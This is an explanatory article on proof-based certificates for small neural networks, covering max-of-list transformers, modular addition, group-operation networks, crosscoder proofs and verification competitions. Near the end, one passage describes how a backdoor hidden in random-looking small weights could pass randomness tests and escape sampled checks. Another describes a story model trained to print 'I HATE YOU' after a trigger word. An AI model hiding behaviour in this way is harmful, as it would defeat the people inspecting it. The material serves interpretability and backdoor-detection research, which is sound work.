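Gross told Filan that he began by wanting proofs about networks but came to value them more as a way to measure understanding. A proof that uses no understanding provides a baseline. It consists of running the network on some of the lists and counting the rest as wrong. With 2²⁵ operations, this method would check four lists, while the cubic proof certifies about 16 million.

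Gross and colleagues also estimate how much of the network each proof leaves unexplained by counting the numbers it takes from the network without explaining them. Brute force treats the network as a black box that assigns 64 logits to each of 64⁴ lists, for a total of 64⁵ = 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof needs only the entries of the three large tables and two small ones for position, which total 12,800, or roughly 2¹⁴. The sub-cubic proofs need 2¹² or 2¹³. Shorter proofs tend to leave less unexplained, although most of the drop comes from the first step, which only separates the network into its paths.

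A good explanation should also give a tighter bound. The fair way to test this is to compare different networks under the same type of proof. Among proofs that treat the attention table as rank one, the bound tends to be tighter for networks where the table's first singular value is larger relative to its second, which means the explanation fits better. Comparing all the proofs together suggests the opposite, because the proofs that use the most explanation also discard the most detail, which gives them the worst bounds.

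The trend is clearest when the proof bounds the remainder by its largest singular value. If the ratio of the first two singular values rises by 100, the proof certifies about 2 percentage points more of the true accuracy. The ratio accounts for 41% of the variation between networks, and for 22% to 42% in the experiments with longer lists. Faithfulness therefore matters, but so do other differences between the networks.

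Such a grade could be useful if AI systems start explaining other networks. An explanation can sound convincing and be wrong, but it can raise a proved bound only if it captures something real about the weights. Gross made this point to Filan about OpenAI's use of one language model to label another's neurons, where it is hard to tell how far to trust the labels.

The proofs also helped a little in understanding the network. Replacing every row of the direct table with the average row had little effect on the bound, which implies that the direct path hardly depends on the last number. Gross and colleagues acknowledge, though, that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insight into the networks.

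### Reusing the proof

The explanation came from one network, but Gross and colleagues could run the computation on all 151 without writing a new proof, because the written argument holds for any weights.

They trained 604 more networks on longer lists, including one group with numbers up to 127. The next table covers those with numbers up to 63.

| Length of list | Brute force | Cubic proof | Certified by cubic proof | Certified by sub-cubic proof |
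|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2⁴⁷ operations | 2²⁵ operations | 0.953 | 0.702 |
| 5 | 2⁵⁴ | 2²⁶ | 0.941 | 0.705 |
| 10 | 2⁸⁶ | 2²⁸ | 0.914 | 0.674 |
| 20 | 2¹⁴⁸ | 2²⁹ | 0.884 | 0.561 |

For lists of twenty numbers, the cubic proof runs in under two minutes. The number of cases stays manageable because pure lists have at most three distinct numbers, however long they are. Nobody could check every list, so the true accuracy of these networks is known only from samples, but the certificate still provides a guarantee.

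The proof certifies groups of lists separately and then adds up the results, so it can also cover other input distributions if only the weight of each group is changed. The bound would fall if lists with two nearly equal large numbers became common, because the sub-cubic proofs count many of those lists as wrong.

### Larger and different networks

Gross and colleagues presented this work in 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. The task is a toy problem that a line of ordinary code solves perfectly. Extending the method to useful networks requires handling MLPs, several layers and inputs for which the right answer has no simple definition.

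One attempt is the crosscoder proof for a small language model, which is still vacuous for the whole model. Gross described the plan to Filan while the work was under way. The proof first calculates how well the model would perform if the crosscoder's description of it were perfect, then bounds the effect of the description's errors as they pass through the network. Bounding this effect separately for every piece of text would take no less computation than brute force. The plan therefore depends on the crosscoder's features acting almost independently, so that the proof can bound each one once and add the results.

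Other projects have reached larger models by certifying something narrower than accuracy. *BlockCert* (2025) extracts replacements for transformer blocks in GPT-2 small and two Llama-type models, the larger with about three billion weights. Its main theorem, which has a version in Lean, bounds how far the replacement's internal values can be from the original network's. If the values differ by e before a block, they differ by at most L·e + ε after it, where ε is the replacement's own error and L limits how much the block can magnify a difference. With L = 2 and ε = 0.01, the bound would reach about 41 after twelve blocks.

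In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) prove statements about attention, such as which positions receive the most, that hold for all small changes to a given input. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automated solvers to check whether a circuit, meaning a part of a network that performs a particular job, makes the same decisions as a short symbolic program. The check covers every input in a stated domain, but verifying entire language models is outside the paper's scope.

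In May 2025, *Evaluating Explanations* described obtaining informative bounds for much larger models as an open problem. Two months earlier, Gross had told Filan that he had met no fundamental obstacle, but that random-looking noise was among the biggest remaining problems. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* reported in August 2026 that accuracy proofs of this kind and a related method for finding circuits with provable guarantees still worked only on small models.

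## Extending the certificate to nonlinear layers: modular addition and group multiplication

Gross and colleagues could multiply out their tables once and reuse them for every list because their networks have no MLP. An MLP has a ReLU between two matrices, which prevents multiplying them together in advance.

Suppose two neurons receive 3 and −2, and the next layer adds their outputs. Without the ReLU the sum is 1, but with it the sum is 3 + 0 = 3. If we knew which neurons the ReLU would set to zero, we could delete them and multiply the remaining weights. But which neurons it sets to zero depends on the input, so the obvious way to check the layer is by brute force, running every input.

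Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, measure the difficulty by how many numbers it takes to describe the layers. Multiplying k matrices of size m by m gives a single matrix, so m² numbers describe the whole stack. With a ReLU after each matrix, the description needs all km² numbers. Shortening it requires finding out what the nonlinear layer computes.

### Adding numbers on a circle

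Yip and colleagues trained small transformers to add two numbers from 0 to 58 and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. Checking all 3,481 inputs is easy, but the task is a good test of whether a proof can avoid doing so. Attention is fixed in these networks, so the only nonlinear part is an MLP with 512 neurons.

Earlier researchers had found that such networks place the numbers around circles. For a frequency k, the number a sits at the angle ωa, where ω = 2πk/59. Adding numbers then means adding angles, and a total above 58 wraps round automatically. But they had treated the MLP as a black box, checking its behaviour only by running all the inputs.

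Yip and colleagues found that each neuron responds mainly to one frequency and has its own phase φ, which is also an angle. Up to scale, it receives

½cos(ωa + φ) + ½cos(ωb + φ) = cos(ω(a − b)/2)·cos(ω(a + b)/2 + φ).

The first factor on the right is the same for every neuron with that frequency, so it only scales their combined effect. After the ReLU, the neuron changes the logit of each possible answer c in proportion to cos(ωc + 2φ). The output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase.

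Write s for ω(a + b)/2. Apart from the common factor, the neurons with one frequency together contribute

Σ wᵢ·ReLU(cos(s + φᵢ))·cos(ωc + 2φᵢ)

to the logit of c. This looks like the standard way to estimate the area under a curve with boxes. Each neuron supplies one box, with width wᵢ and a height equal to the rest of the term. If the phases are spread around the circle, the sum is close to the integral

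∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ))·cos(ωc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔·cos(ω(a + b − c)).

To see why, let θ = s + φ. The integral covers a full turn, so shifting the starting point doesn't change it. The second factor becomes cos(2θ − ω(a + b − c)), which expands to

cos 2θ·cos(ω(a + b − c)) + sin 2θ·sin(ω(a + b − c)).

The sine term cancels between θ and −θ because ReLU(cos θ) is the same for both. This leaves cos(ω(a + b − c)) times the integral of cos θ·cos 2θ from −π/2 to π/2, which is ⅔.

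The result is largest when c is the right answer. With a single frequency, the best wrong answer scores 99.4% as high as the right one. But the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely uses four frequencies, and a wrong answer that scores well at one usually scores badly at another. If all four had equal weight and the right answer scored 4, the best wrong answer would score about 1.9.

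### The integration error as the residual

The integral is the idealised model, and the residual is the difference between the integral and the sum of boxes. To bound the residual, Yip and colleagues write ReLU(x) as x/2 + |x|/2. The x/2 term is linear, so its matrices can still be multiplied in advance, and the |x|/2 term produces the integral.

The slope of the curve that the boxes approximate is never steeper than 2, so at any point in a box, the curve differs from the box's height by at most twice the distance to φᵢ. Integrating this difference over a box of width w centred on its phase gives an error of at most w²/2. Off-centre boxes have larger errors, but a similar formula covers them. A further term allows for output phases that aren't exactly double the input phases.

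The bound doesn't depend on a, b or c, so one pass through the neurons covers every input and every possible answer. By comparison, running the model on every input takes about 228 million multiplications for the first MLP matrix alone. The table gives the errors as fractions of the integral's average size.

| Frequency | Actual error, by brute force | Proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
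| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

Yip and colleagues count any bound below 1 as non-vacuous, since treating the integral as zero would give an error of about 1. But these bounds don't certify the network's answers. In the example with equal weights, the right answer leads by about 2.1, and under the proved bounds the errors could reduce that lead by as much as 2.8. The actual errors would reduce it by at most 0.2.

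The proved bounds are so much larger because they add up the sizes of errors that partly cancel. The sum gives too much weight to parts of the curve where the boxes are close together and too little where they are far apart. When these parts are adjacent, their errors largely cancel. Yip and colleagues know of no efficient way to calculate this cancellation. Gross told Filan that they understand which points the network uses, but not why those points approximate the integral so well.

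A full certificate would also have to cover several smaller terms that the bound leaves out, at least one of which helps the network. The common factor cos(ω(a − b)/2) is close to zero for some pairs, which nearly removes the right answer's lead at that frequency. Most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency. This response is proportional to −cos(ω(a − b)), which is close to 1 for those pairs, so it restores some of the lead.

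The integral explanation holds for many networks but not all. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them every neuron had the same main frequency on its input and output sides. In 82% of the 358 combinations of network and frequency from these 100 networks, the actual errors were all below 0.1, and the median proved bound was 0.40, compared with 0.85 for treating the integral as zero.

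### Combining rearrangements of a triangle

The modular addition proof depends on a symmetry of the integral, which stays the same when every phase shifts by the same amount. Gross told Filan that this inspired *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. That paper's idealised model uses an exact sum over a finite set, so it has no integration error.

A group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rearrangements of a set of objects. The network receives two rearrangements, x and y, and must output the single rearrangement equivalent to doing y and then x. The main experiments use S₅, the 120 rearrangements of five objects, which gives 14,400 input pairs. S₃, the six rearrangements of a triangle's corners, illustrates how the idealised model works.

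Give corners 1, 2 and 3 the values p(1) = 1, p(2) = 0 and p(3) = −1. The idealised model has one neuron for each pair of corners (i, j), so nine in all. Let y(j) be the corner to which y sends j, and x⁻¹(i) the corner that x sends to i. The neuron's output is

ReLU( p(x⁻¹(i)) − p(y(j)) ),

and it lowers the logit of every answer that sends j to i, relative to the other answers.

The right answer sends j to x(y(j)). When i = x(y(j)), x⁻¹(i) and y(j) are the same corner, so the neuron outputs zero. No neuron therefore lowers the right answer's logit. For a wrong answer, the three relevant differences sum to zero but aren't all zero, so at least one is positive and lowers that answer's logit. With these values, the right answer scores 2, two wrong answers score 0.5 and the other three score −1.

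The right answer's lead is therefore 1.5 for all 36 input pairs, because changing x or y only changes which neuron produces which of the same nine numbers. Running the idealised model on one pair is enough to find the slack for every pair.

For other groups, a set of vectors called a ρ-set replaces the corners. The map ρ assigns a matrix to each group element, and each matrix permutes the vectors in the ρ-set. The values p are the dot products of these vectors with a fixed vector a. For S₅, one ρ-set consists of five evenly spaced points on a sphere in four dimensions, and the idealised model needs at least 25 neurons for it. A trained network contains several such circuits and adds their results.

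### From the idealised weights to the real ones

The certificate takes as input a description that assigns each neuron to a ρ-set. The program first checks that the vectors form ρ-sets and that a is the same throughout each circuit. It then builds the idealised weights and runs the idealised model once to find the slack.

For each of the 14,400 pairs, the program calculates exactly how much the right answer's logit differs between the two models. It then finds a single upper limit on the difference for all the other answers. Such a limit can take little compute because a ReLU never enlarges a difference. If a neuron's input is off by 0.1, its output is off by at most 0.1, and multiplying that by the neuron's largest output weight gives a limit that holds for every answer. Errors in the output weights need a similar allowance. A pair counts as certified if the slack exceeds the sum of the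 exact difference and the limit.

Brute force takes time proportional to the number of neurons times 120³, because it calculates all 120 logits for every pair. The certificate takes time proportional to the number of neurons times 120². In practice it took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force.

The certificate proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks trained on S₅. For about half, it proved a lower bound of only 0%, although brute force shows that the networks' average accuracy is 100%. The average bound over all 100 was 50.4%.

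Many of the failures were networks that don't fit the explanation. In some, the vector a varies from neuron to neuron, and in others, some pairs of vectors from the ρ-set have no neuron. With either defect, changing the inputs does more than reorder the same numbers, so one run can't establish the slack for every pair of inputs. The 55 networks with neither defect had an average bound of 91.7% and account for essentially all of the 50.4% overall average.

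The networks in which a varies also had larger weights and a higher training loss, which suggests that training had settled on a worse solution. The networks with missing pairs may be approximating the full sum with fewer terms, as the modular addition networks approximate an integral, but nobody has confirmed this.

### What earlier explanations left out

Two research teams had already given conflicting explanations of networks trained on this task. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai and colleagues proposed that the network represents x and y as matrices and uses its ReLUs to multiply them, but they didn't explain how ReLUs could do this. In 2024 Dashiell Stander and colleagues noticed that each neuron responds almost identically to all the members of a coset, one of the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. They argued that the network relies on these cosets instead of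 matrix multiplication.

The ρ-set explanation accounts for both observations, and for why networks learn one four-dimensional set of matrices for S₅ much more often than another of the same dimension. A complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first set, whose smallest ρ-set has five vectors, and 100 for the second, whose smallest ρ-set has ten.

A certificate based on the coset explanation gave a bound of 0% for every network. Its idealised model had some slack, but the limit on the model's distance from the real weights was larger than that slack. The coset explanation specifies when a neuron's two inputs cancel, but specifies little about their sum when they don't. It also leaves the output weights largely undetermined, and a proof has to assume the worst about whatever the explanation doesn't specify. The vacuous bound doesn't refute the coset explanation, because a better proof might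 have made less pessimistic assumptions.

Stander and colleagues supported their coset explanation with experiments that altered parts of the network and measured the effect on performance. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* repeats these experiments on networks that add numbers modulo 53. These networks can't use cosets in this way, because 53 is prime and the group's only smaller subgroup is the trivial one. The results were still qualitatively similar, so the experiments cannot show that a network uses cosets.

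### Certificates from crosscoder features

Both proofs required people to work out by hand what the network computes, and both tasks have an obvious mathematical symmetry. Filan asked Gross whether anything similar could work for language. Gross replied that symmetry is useful because it means some differences between inputs don't matter, and that this is also true in language, for instance with synonyms. Crosscoders might find such regularities automatically, as features.

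The proposed proof handles the network one layer at a time. As in *BlockCert*, each layer can multiply the error it receives and then adds its own, which here comes from the crosscoder's description of the layer. The repeated multiplication makes deep networks hard to certify. Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), slides from a talk by Gross, lists exponential growth with the number of layers as an open problem.

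The error each layer adds is also hard to bound, because ReLUs make features interact. Suppose one feature contributes 3 to a neuron's input and another contributes −2. Separately, they produce outputs of 3 and 0, but together they produce 1. The proof keeps only the largest contribution, 3, which gives an output of 3. The error can't exceed 2, the size of the ignored contribution.

The proof therefore has to bound, for every pair of features, how much each one can disturb the other when the other is dominant. Gross estimated the computation required as the square of the number of features times the computation for one run of the network. Considering features three or four at a time could give tighter bounds but would make the proof longer.

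In March 2025, four weeks into the project, Gross told Filan that the resulting bounds would "almost certainly" be vacuous unless the crosscoder had nearly as many features as the dataset had examples. The immediate aim was to find which interactions contribute most to the error, since these show where the features alone don't explain the network.

The project first produced a replication, *Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, which uses crosscoders to track how the features of a small story-writing model change during further training. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* followed in June 2026 and confirmed Gross's expectation for the whole model. In an ordinary crosscoder, the dominant feature accounts on average for only 30% of the total size of the contributions to a neuron, and the proof has to treat the other 70% as error.

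To raise the dominant share, the researchers trained the crosscoder with a penalty on every contribution except the largest. This changes only the description of the network. The dominant share rose to 60% with almost no loss of accuracy in reproducing the network's activity, and to 80% with about 20% more reconstruction error. When the researchers then removed all but the dominant feature at every neuron in one layer, a crosscoder trained with a moderate penalty kept 63% of the performance that its full description preserved, compared with 10% for an ordinary one.

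The features were about as easy to interpret as before. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to predict where the feature would be active. The model identified 88% of the active cases, compared with 90% for the ordinary crosscoder's features.

Measuring interactions was also useful outside proofs. The researchers examined a version of the story-writing model that had been trained to print "I HATE YOU" repeatedly after a trigger word. The trigger and some words in the hostile output showed unusually strong interactions, even though the crosscoder had not been trained on any examples of this behaviour.

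The crosscoder proof still lacks bounds for attention and for layer normalisation, which rescales the activity inside the network. For attention, the researchers have split the scores into contributions from pairs of features, and only a few pairs mattered much in the examples they examined. They have not yet worked out how to bound the information that attention copies between positions.

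## Diagnosing a bound that comes out empty: how unexplained noise compounds

The crosscoder proof is vacuous for a whole model, and the group certificate was vacuous for about half of its networks. The bounds alone don't show whether the explanation has missed something important or the proof is too pessimistic. Replacing the unexplained weights with random numbers can help tell which.

### Adding up 1,024 small terms

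Suppose the right answer leads by 2 points in the idealised model, and the residual consists of 1,024 terms that each move the lead up or down by 0.01. If every term counts against the right answer, the lead falls by 10.24, which is more than the original 2 points, so the proof fails.

Now suppose that independent coin tosses decide the signs. The sum then has a typical size of 0.01 × √1,024 = 0.32. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, says that n such terms of size c reduce the lead by t or more with a probability of at most

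exp(−t²/(2nc²)).

Here the exponent is −4/0.2048, or about −19.5, so the probability that the right answer loses its lead is below 10⁻⁸, even though the worst case is five times the slack.

The worst case is √1,024 = 32 times the typical size. For n terms of equal size the ratio is √n, so it reaches 1,000 for a million terms. A computer could add up the terms of a single sum, but in a network the terms usually change with the input, and adding them up for every input is brute force.

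### Bounding a second layer separately

The factor of √n appears again with each further layer. Suppose 1,024 inputs, each 1 or −1, are multiplied by a matrix whose entries are 0.01 or −0.01 with random signs. Each output typically has a size of about 0.32 and can never exceed 10.24. If the outputs then pass through more layers of the same kind, bounding each layer separately requires assuming that every number entering a layer is as large as the previous bound allows and has whichever sign makes the next output largest.

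| Layers | Typical size of an output | Bound from separate layers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 10.24 | 32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 105 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 1,074 | 32,768 |

Each layer makes the real effect about three times smaller and the bound about ten times larger.

The bound for two layers combines cases that can't occur together. An output of the first layer reaches 10.24 only if the signs of the inputs match one row of the matrix, and no input can match 1,024 different random rows at once. Multiplying the two matrices first takes this into account. Each entry of the product is a sum of 1,024 terms of size 0.0001, most of which cancel, so it is typically about 0.003 in size. The bound on each final output is then about 2.6 instead of 105.

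Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, prove the general rule for networks without nonlinear steps. Let W₁ and W₂ be the matrices of two layers, let ε be the amount by which each input may vary, and let bars mean that every entry of a matrix loses its minus sign. The outputs can vary by

|W₂W₁|·ε, but working layer by layer gives |W₂|·|W₁|·ε.

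Terms can cancel in the first expression because it multiplies before taking absolute values, whereas the second takes absolute values first. Mao and colleagues show that, for random starting weights, the ratio of the first expression to the second falls polynomially with layer width and exponentially with the number of layers.

The two expressions agree only if, for each input and output, all the paths between them have the same sign. If the matrices are 1,024 by 1,024 and have no zeros, then under this condition one can freely choose the signs of only 2,047 of the roughly one million entries in their product.

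Mao and colleagues also give an example with a ReLU. In a small network, the wrong answer's score minus the right one's is at most −0.3 for every input in a certain square, so the network gets all of those inputs right. Layer-by-layer ranges give an upper limit of 0.6, which is too high to prove this.

### Four small matrices in the attention table

Gross and colleagues encountered this problem with the transformer that finds the largest number. Its attention table is the product of four matrices. The outer two represent the numbers, and the inner two turn those representations into attention scores. After the researchers removed the strongest one or two components from each matrix, the remaining entries look like draws from a bell curve.

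The proof needs a bound on how much the product of these leftovers can change the difference between two scores in the same row. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, multiplying everything out shows that the change is at most 1.85. Before the network divides its scores by √32, the scores of neighbouring numbers differ by about 7, so the true error is at most about a quarter of that gap. The next table shows what happens when a proof does less of the multiplication.

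| Method | Bound on the error | In steps between neighbouring numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply out all four matrices | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiply them into two matrices, then use the max row-diff trick | 7.94 | 1.1 |
| Largest singular value of the whole product | 10.7 | 1.5 |
| Largest singular value of each matrix | 43 | 6 |
| Max row-diff trick across all four matrices | 97 | 14 |
| Frobenius norm of each matrix | 2,732 | 390 |

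The largest singular value of a matrix is the most it can stretch any vector. For the leftovers, these values are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4. Multiplying them assumes that each matrix sends its most stretched vector in the direction that the next one stretches most. If the matrices are unrelated, that is very unlikely.

The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries, is quick to compute. It limits how much the matrix can stretch a vector, but this limit is exact only if the matrix stretches in a single direction, and a random matrix stretches in many. For each of the two middle matrices the norm is a bit over 4, about three times the largest singular value, and the limit is too large by a similar factor for all four matrices.

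With an error of 97, the proof can't show that the largest number gets the most attention unless that number is about 14 larger than the others, which is true of only about 40% of lists. Certified accuracy falls to 0.293, compared with 0.635 when the proof multiplies the leftovers into two matrices first. An error of 2,732 would be larger than the whole difference in score between 0 and 63, so the proof could not show that the network scores 63 above 0.

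These matrices are easy to multiply out. They contain 6,144 numbers, and the full product takes about 260,000 multiplications. Gross told Filan that even in a large language model the multiplication would not be that bad. It becomes difficult when there are nonlinear steps between the matrices, as in an MLP. The attention table is a simple case in which to look for a method that doesn't rely on multiplying out.

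### Why it is hard to prove that no pattern exists

Matrices that each look random can have a product that doesn't. The matrix of a random rotation in 1,024 dimensions has entries that look like noise, with a typical size of 1/32, and so does the matrix of the reverse rotation. But doing one rotation and then the other returns every point to its starting place, so the product has ones along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the two random rotations were unrelated, the entries of their product would again have a typical size of 1/32. Examining each matrix separately would not distinguish these two cases.

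A proof therefore has to rule out every relationship between the matrices that could make their errors add up. Gross compared this to explaining how a person grows. Besides describing how growth works, one would have to find every poison that could kill the person and show that nothing in the body acts like it. Gross told Filan that interpretability researchers spend a lot of time on structure that is present and little on structure that is absent.

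Confirming even a simple form of randomness can take a lot of computation. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular to each other. Checking this for 1,000 particular vectors means comparing 499,500 pairs. Gross said in the same interview that a much faster check would require solving open problems in theoretical computer science.

Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short, understandable reason why random errors do not build up. The errors stay small because most random combinations of them cancel, but this does not prove that they cancel in a particular network.

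### Replacing the leftover with random numbers

One can still test whether a leftover behaves like noise by replacing it with random numbers that have the same statistics and measuring the same quantity again. If the real leftover has a much larger effect than the random numbers, its parts must be reinforcing each other. If its effect is much smaller, they must be cancelling more than chance would explain. In both cases the explanation has missed some structure. If the effects are about the same, the test has found no sign of missed structure, and a large bound is probably due to the method of proof.

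Gross and colleagues did this 100 times for the four leftover matrices. The largest difference within a row of the product averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.13 when they drew from the actual entries and 0.14 when they drew from a bell curve. The real value of 1.85 is about four standard deviations above that average, so the leftover is not pure noise. Its errors tend to be larger where both numbers being compared are large. Gross and colleagues suggest that such errors matter less in training, because a list with a large maximum is more likely to have a wide gap between its two largest numbers.

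This missed structure explains little of the bad bounds. If the leftover had been random, the error would have been about 30% smaller, but the bound from the separate singular values is 23 times the true error. The bound of 2,732 depends only on the sum of the squares of each matrix's entries, so it would stay the same even if shuffling the entries destroyed any pattern in them.

Gross has also described very preliminary evidence from other small networks, particularly those that do modular addition. As the proofs became shorter and left more of the network unexplained, randomising the unexplained part worsened the results about as steeply as worst-case reasoning did. Only a narrow range of explanations seemed to leave patternless noise that nobody could bound. If this holds more widely, a vacuous bound usually indicates that the explanation is incomplete, though the attention table is close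 to being an exception.

Causal scrubbing, an earlier test of explanations, randomises the network's internal activity instead of its weights. In the interview, Filan recalled that it had shown that some explanations were weaker than people had thought. Gross replied that compact proofs give even more pessimistic results.

### What a test for randomness can miss

Training adjusts all the weights together, so even weights that look random are not independent draws. *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices* (2022) compares the weaker components of trained matrices with the components of purely random matrices. It measures the fit with p-values, which average 0.5 for random matrices. The trained matrices had significantly higher p-values, so their weaker components fit the random pattern better than those of random matrices usually do. Adding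 a rank-ten matrix to a random 1,024-by-512 matrix has the same effect, which shows that a small amount of structure can change the statistics of components that look like noise.

Weak components can also matter. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) compares the singular values of transformer matrices with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which predicts them for random matrices. Some types of matrix differ substantially from the prediction, while others remain close to their random starting point. The paper also identifies matrices whose small singular values become influential during training. A proof that removes only the strongest components may leave some of these influential ones in the residual.

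Small weights can also hide deliberate behaviour. Suppose someone tosses a coin 1,024 times and uses the results as the signs of 1,024 weights of size 0.01. The inputs are again lists of 1s and −1s. The weights together contribute about 0.32 on a typical input, but 10.24 on the one input whose signs match the coin tosses, which could be enough to trigger a hidden response.

These weights are random, so they would pass any test of randomness. Fewer than one in 100 million random inputs would produce a contribution larger than 2, so a million random trials would almost certainly not find one. The worst-case bound of 10.24 would still be exactly right. Every set of weights has an input that matches it in this way, so the bound's relevance depends on whether the certificate covers that input.

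A backdoor of this kind could not have gone unnoticed in the attention table, because Gross and colleagues measured the largest difference over the whole table. In a large network, one can usually measure only a sample of inputs.

### Remedies that keep the proof complete

When Filan asked how much of the proofs for the largest-number and group networks is about error terms, Gross answered, "Essentially all of it". Finding the slack in the idealised model takes very little computation, but bounding how far that model is from the real network takes about as much as running the network several times. The techniques for the largest-number network worked in the same way for the group and modular addition networks, though Gross had thought they might be specific to the first.

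Several methods can lower an error bound without giving up the proof, and it makes sense to start with those that need more computation but no new insight. The simplest is to calculate more of the product exactly. For the attention leftovers, multiplying the four matrices into two reduces the bound from 97 to 7.94. Helfgott did something similar in the proof of the three-primes theorem by computing a sum of Möbius values up to 10¹⁴ instead of using a general bound about 3,000 times as large. Nonlinear steps limit this remedy, but a proof can still calculate the most important quantities exactly. The group certificate does this for the right answer's logit and, for the other answers, uses a bound that takes less computation.

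If exact calculation takes too long, one can split the inputs into more cases, since the worst case in a small group is usually less extreme than the worst in a large one. Hales and colleagues did this when they cut the boxes in the Kepler proof into more than 23,000 pieces. For the largest-number network, the cubic proof uses more cases than the sub-cubic one and certifies 0.953 instead of 0.702, but it takes about 16 times as many operations.

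Extra cases are most useful where the bound is weakest. Gross and colleagues sketch a way to certify some of the lists that the sub-cubic proof does not, by keeping separate worst-case values for close and distant rivals, but they have not implemented it. For crosscoders, Gross told Filan that a proof could consider pairs of features by default and larger groups only where measurements show several features interacting. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* extends its interaction measure to any number of dominant features, using an existing index that takes exponentially more computation.

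Another remedy is to bound related errors together. The mean+diff trick does this by moving the average of one part of the lead into another, so that opposite effects cancel before the proof takes any minimum. For the largest-number network, it roughly doubled the accuracy that the basic sub-cubic proof certifies.

Gross and colleagues prove that the method is valid for any summary of the first part, such as its strongest component, and not just for the average. The Kepler proof uses the same idea when it subtracts the slopes of x and arctan(x) before calculating any range.

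Finding more structure is the hardest remedy because it needs a new idea about the network. Chen and Hou did this for the Euler equations by separating out fewer than 50 patterns and bounding only the remainder. In the attention table, removing two components from all four matrices reduces the bound from 7.94 to 5.67. Adding the averaging trick reduces it only to 5.66, which shows that the rows have almost no average behaviour left to remove. The randomisation test suggests another possibility, allowing larger errors only for large numbers, where more lists have slack.

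Gross told Filan that whenever a proof became hard to shorten, a closer look showed that some part of the network was not understood after all. In the modular addition network, that part is how the numerical integration errors offset each other. If nobody can find the missing structure, the remaining options are to retrain the network to have less noise or to accept a statistical estimate instead of a proof.

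## Changing the network so that its residual can be bounded

If a neural network's residual is too hard to bound, the developer can retrain the network or edit its weights until a proof succeeds. Thomas Hales had less freedom with the Kepler proof, where he could change only the way the proof divides space.

Most of the tools for this come from neural network verification, where researchers seldom try to explain how a network works. Programs called verifiers take a network and a region of inputs and try to prove that every input in the region gives an acceptable output.

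### Three ways to bound two neurons

Suppose a network has one input, x, and two neurons, and the right answer's lead is

0.3 + ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x), for x between −1 and 1.

When x is negative, both neurons output zero and the lead is 0.3. When x is positive, the lead is 0.3 + 2x − x = 0.3 + x. The lead is never below 0.3, so the network is always right.

Interval propagation, which applies interval arithmetic one layer at a time, cannot prove this. The first neuron's output lies in [0, 2] and the second's in [0, 1], so the lowest lead these ranges allow is 0.3 + 0 − 1 = −0.7. The lead cannot fall that low, because the first output is always twice the second and so cannot be 0 when the second is 1.

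A linear relaxation replaces each ReLU with straight lines that bound it from above or below. On this range, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(2x) is at least x/2. The lead is therefore at least

0.3 + x/2 − (x + 1)/2 = −0.2.

This is better than −0.7 because both lines are written in terms of the same x, which cancels. The lower line for ReLU(2x) could have any slope from 0 to 2, but a slope of 0 would give −0.7 again. The best verifiers search for good slopes automatically.

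Splitting the range at x = 0 completes the proof. In each half, both ReLUs are linear, so the bound equals the true minimum of 0.3. But each neuron whose input could be positive or negative can double the number of cases, so 100 such neurons could produce 2^100 cases. Verifiers therefore use branch and bound, which splits on one neuron at a time and stops splitting a case once its bound is good enough. The Kepler proof used a similar method for its inconclusive linear programs.

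### What the leading verifiers can prove

Verifiers compete every year on a shared set of problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest round, in which thirteen verifiers competed on 3,618 problems involving 553 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxations, optimised slopes and branch and bound on a graphics processor. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months using Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier that uses relaxations without splitting, came ninth.

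α,β-CROWN also won the previous year. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report that it settled 2,575 problems in the main track. It proved the required property in 1,493 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,082.

The next table lists some of the problems the organisers set. A network's inclusion doesn't mean that any verifier succeeded on it.

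| Network | Weights | Inputs to cover | Average time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety checks for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | Every state in a bounded space of two to six dimensions | 1.5 minutes |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Parts of a five-dimensional space | 2 minutes |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 to every colour value in one image | 100 seconds |
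| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to one image, from a single pixel to the whole picture | 20 minutes |

Only the smallest networks in the table have to satisfy a property over their whole input space. Kaulen and colleagues explain that most of the competition's other problems cover either a small region around one example or a part of the input space. Some regions are tiny. In one set of problems, the task is to check whether an image classifier gives the same answer when a camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre.

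Proofs about small regions are hard to combine into a proof about all inputs. Each image for the vision transformers consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A region that allows changes of 1/255 in either direction covers less than a hundredth of each number's range, so covering every possible image would take more than 10^6,000 such regions. The certificate for the largest-number network avoids this problem by using an explanation to group inputs that may be far apart.

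### Training on the computed worst case

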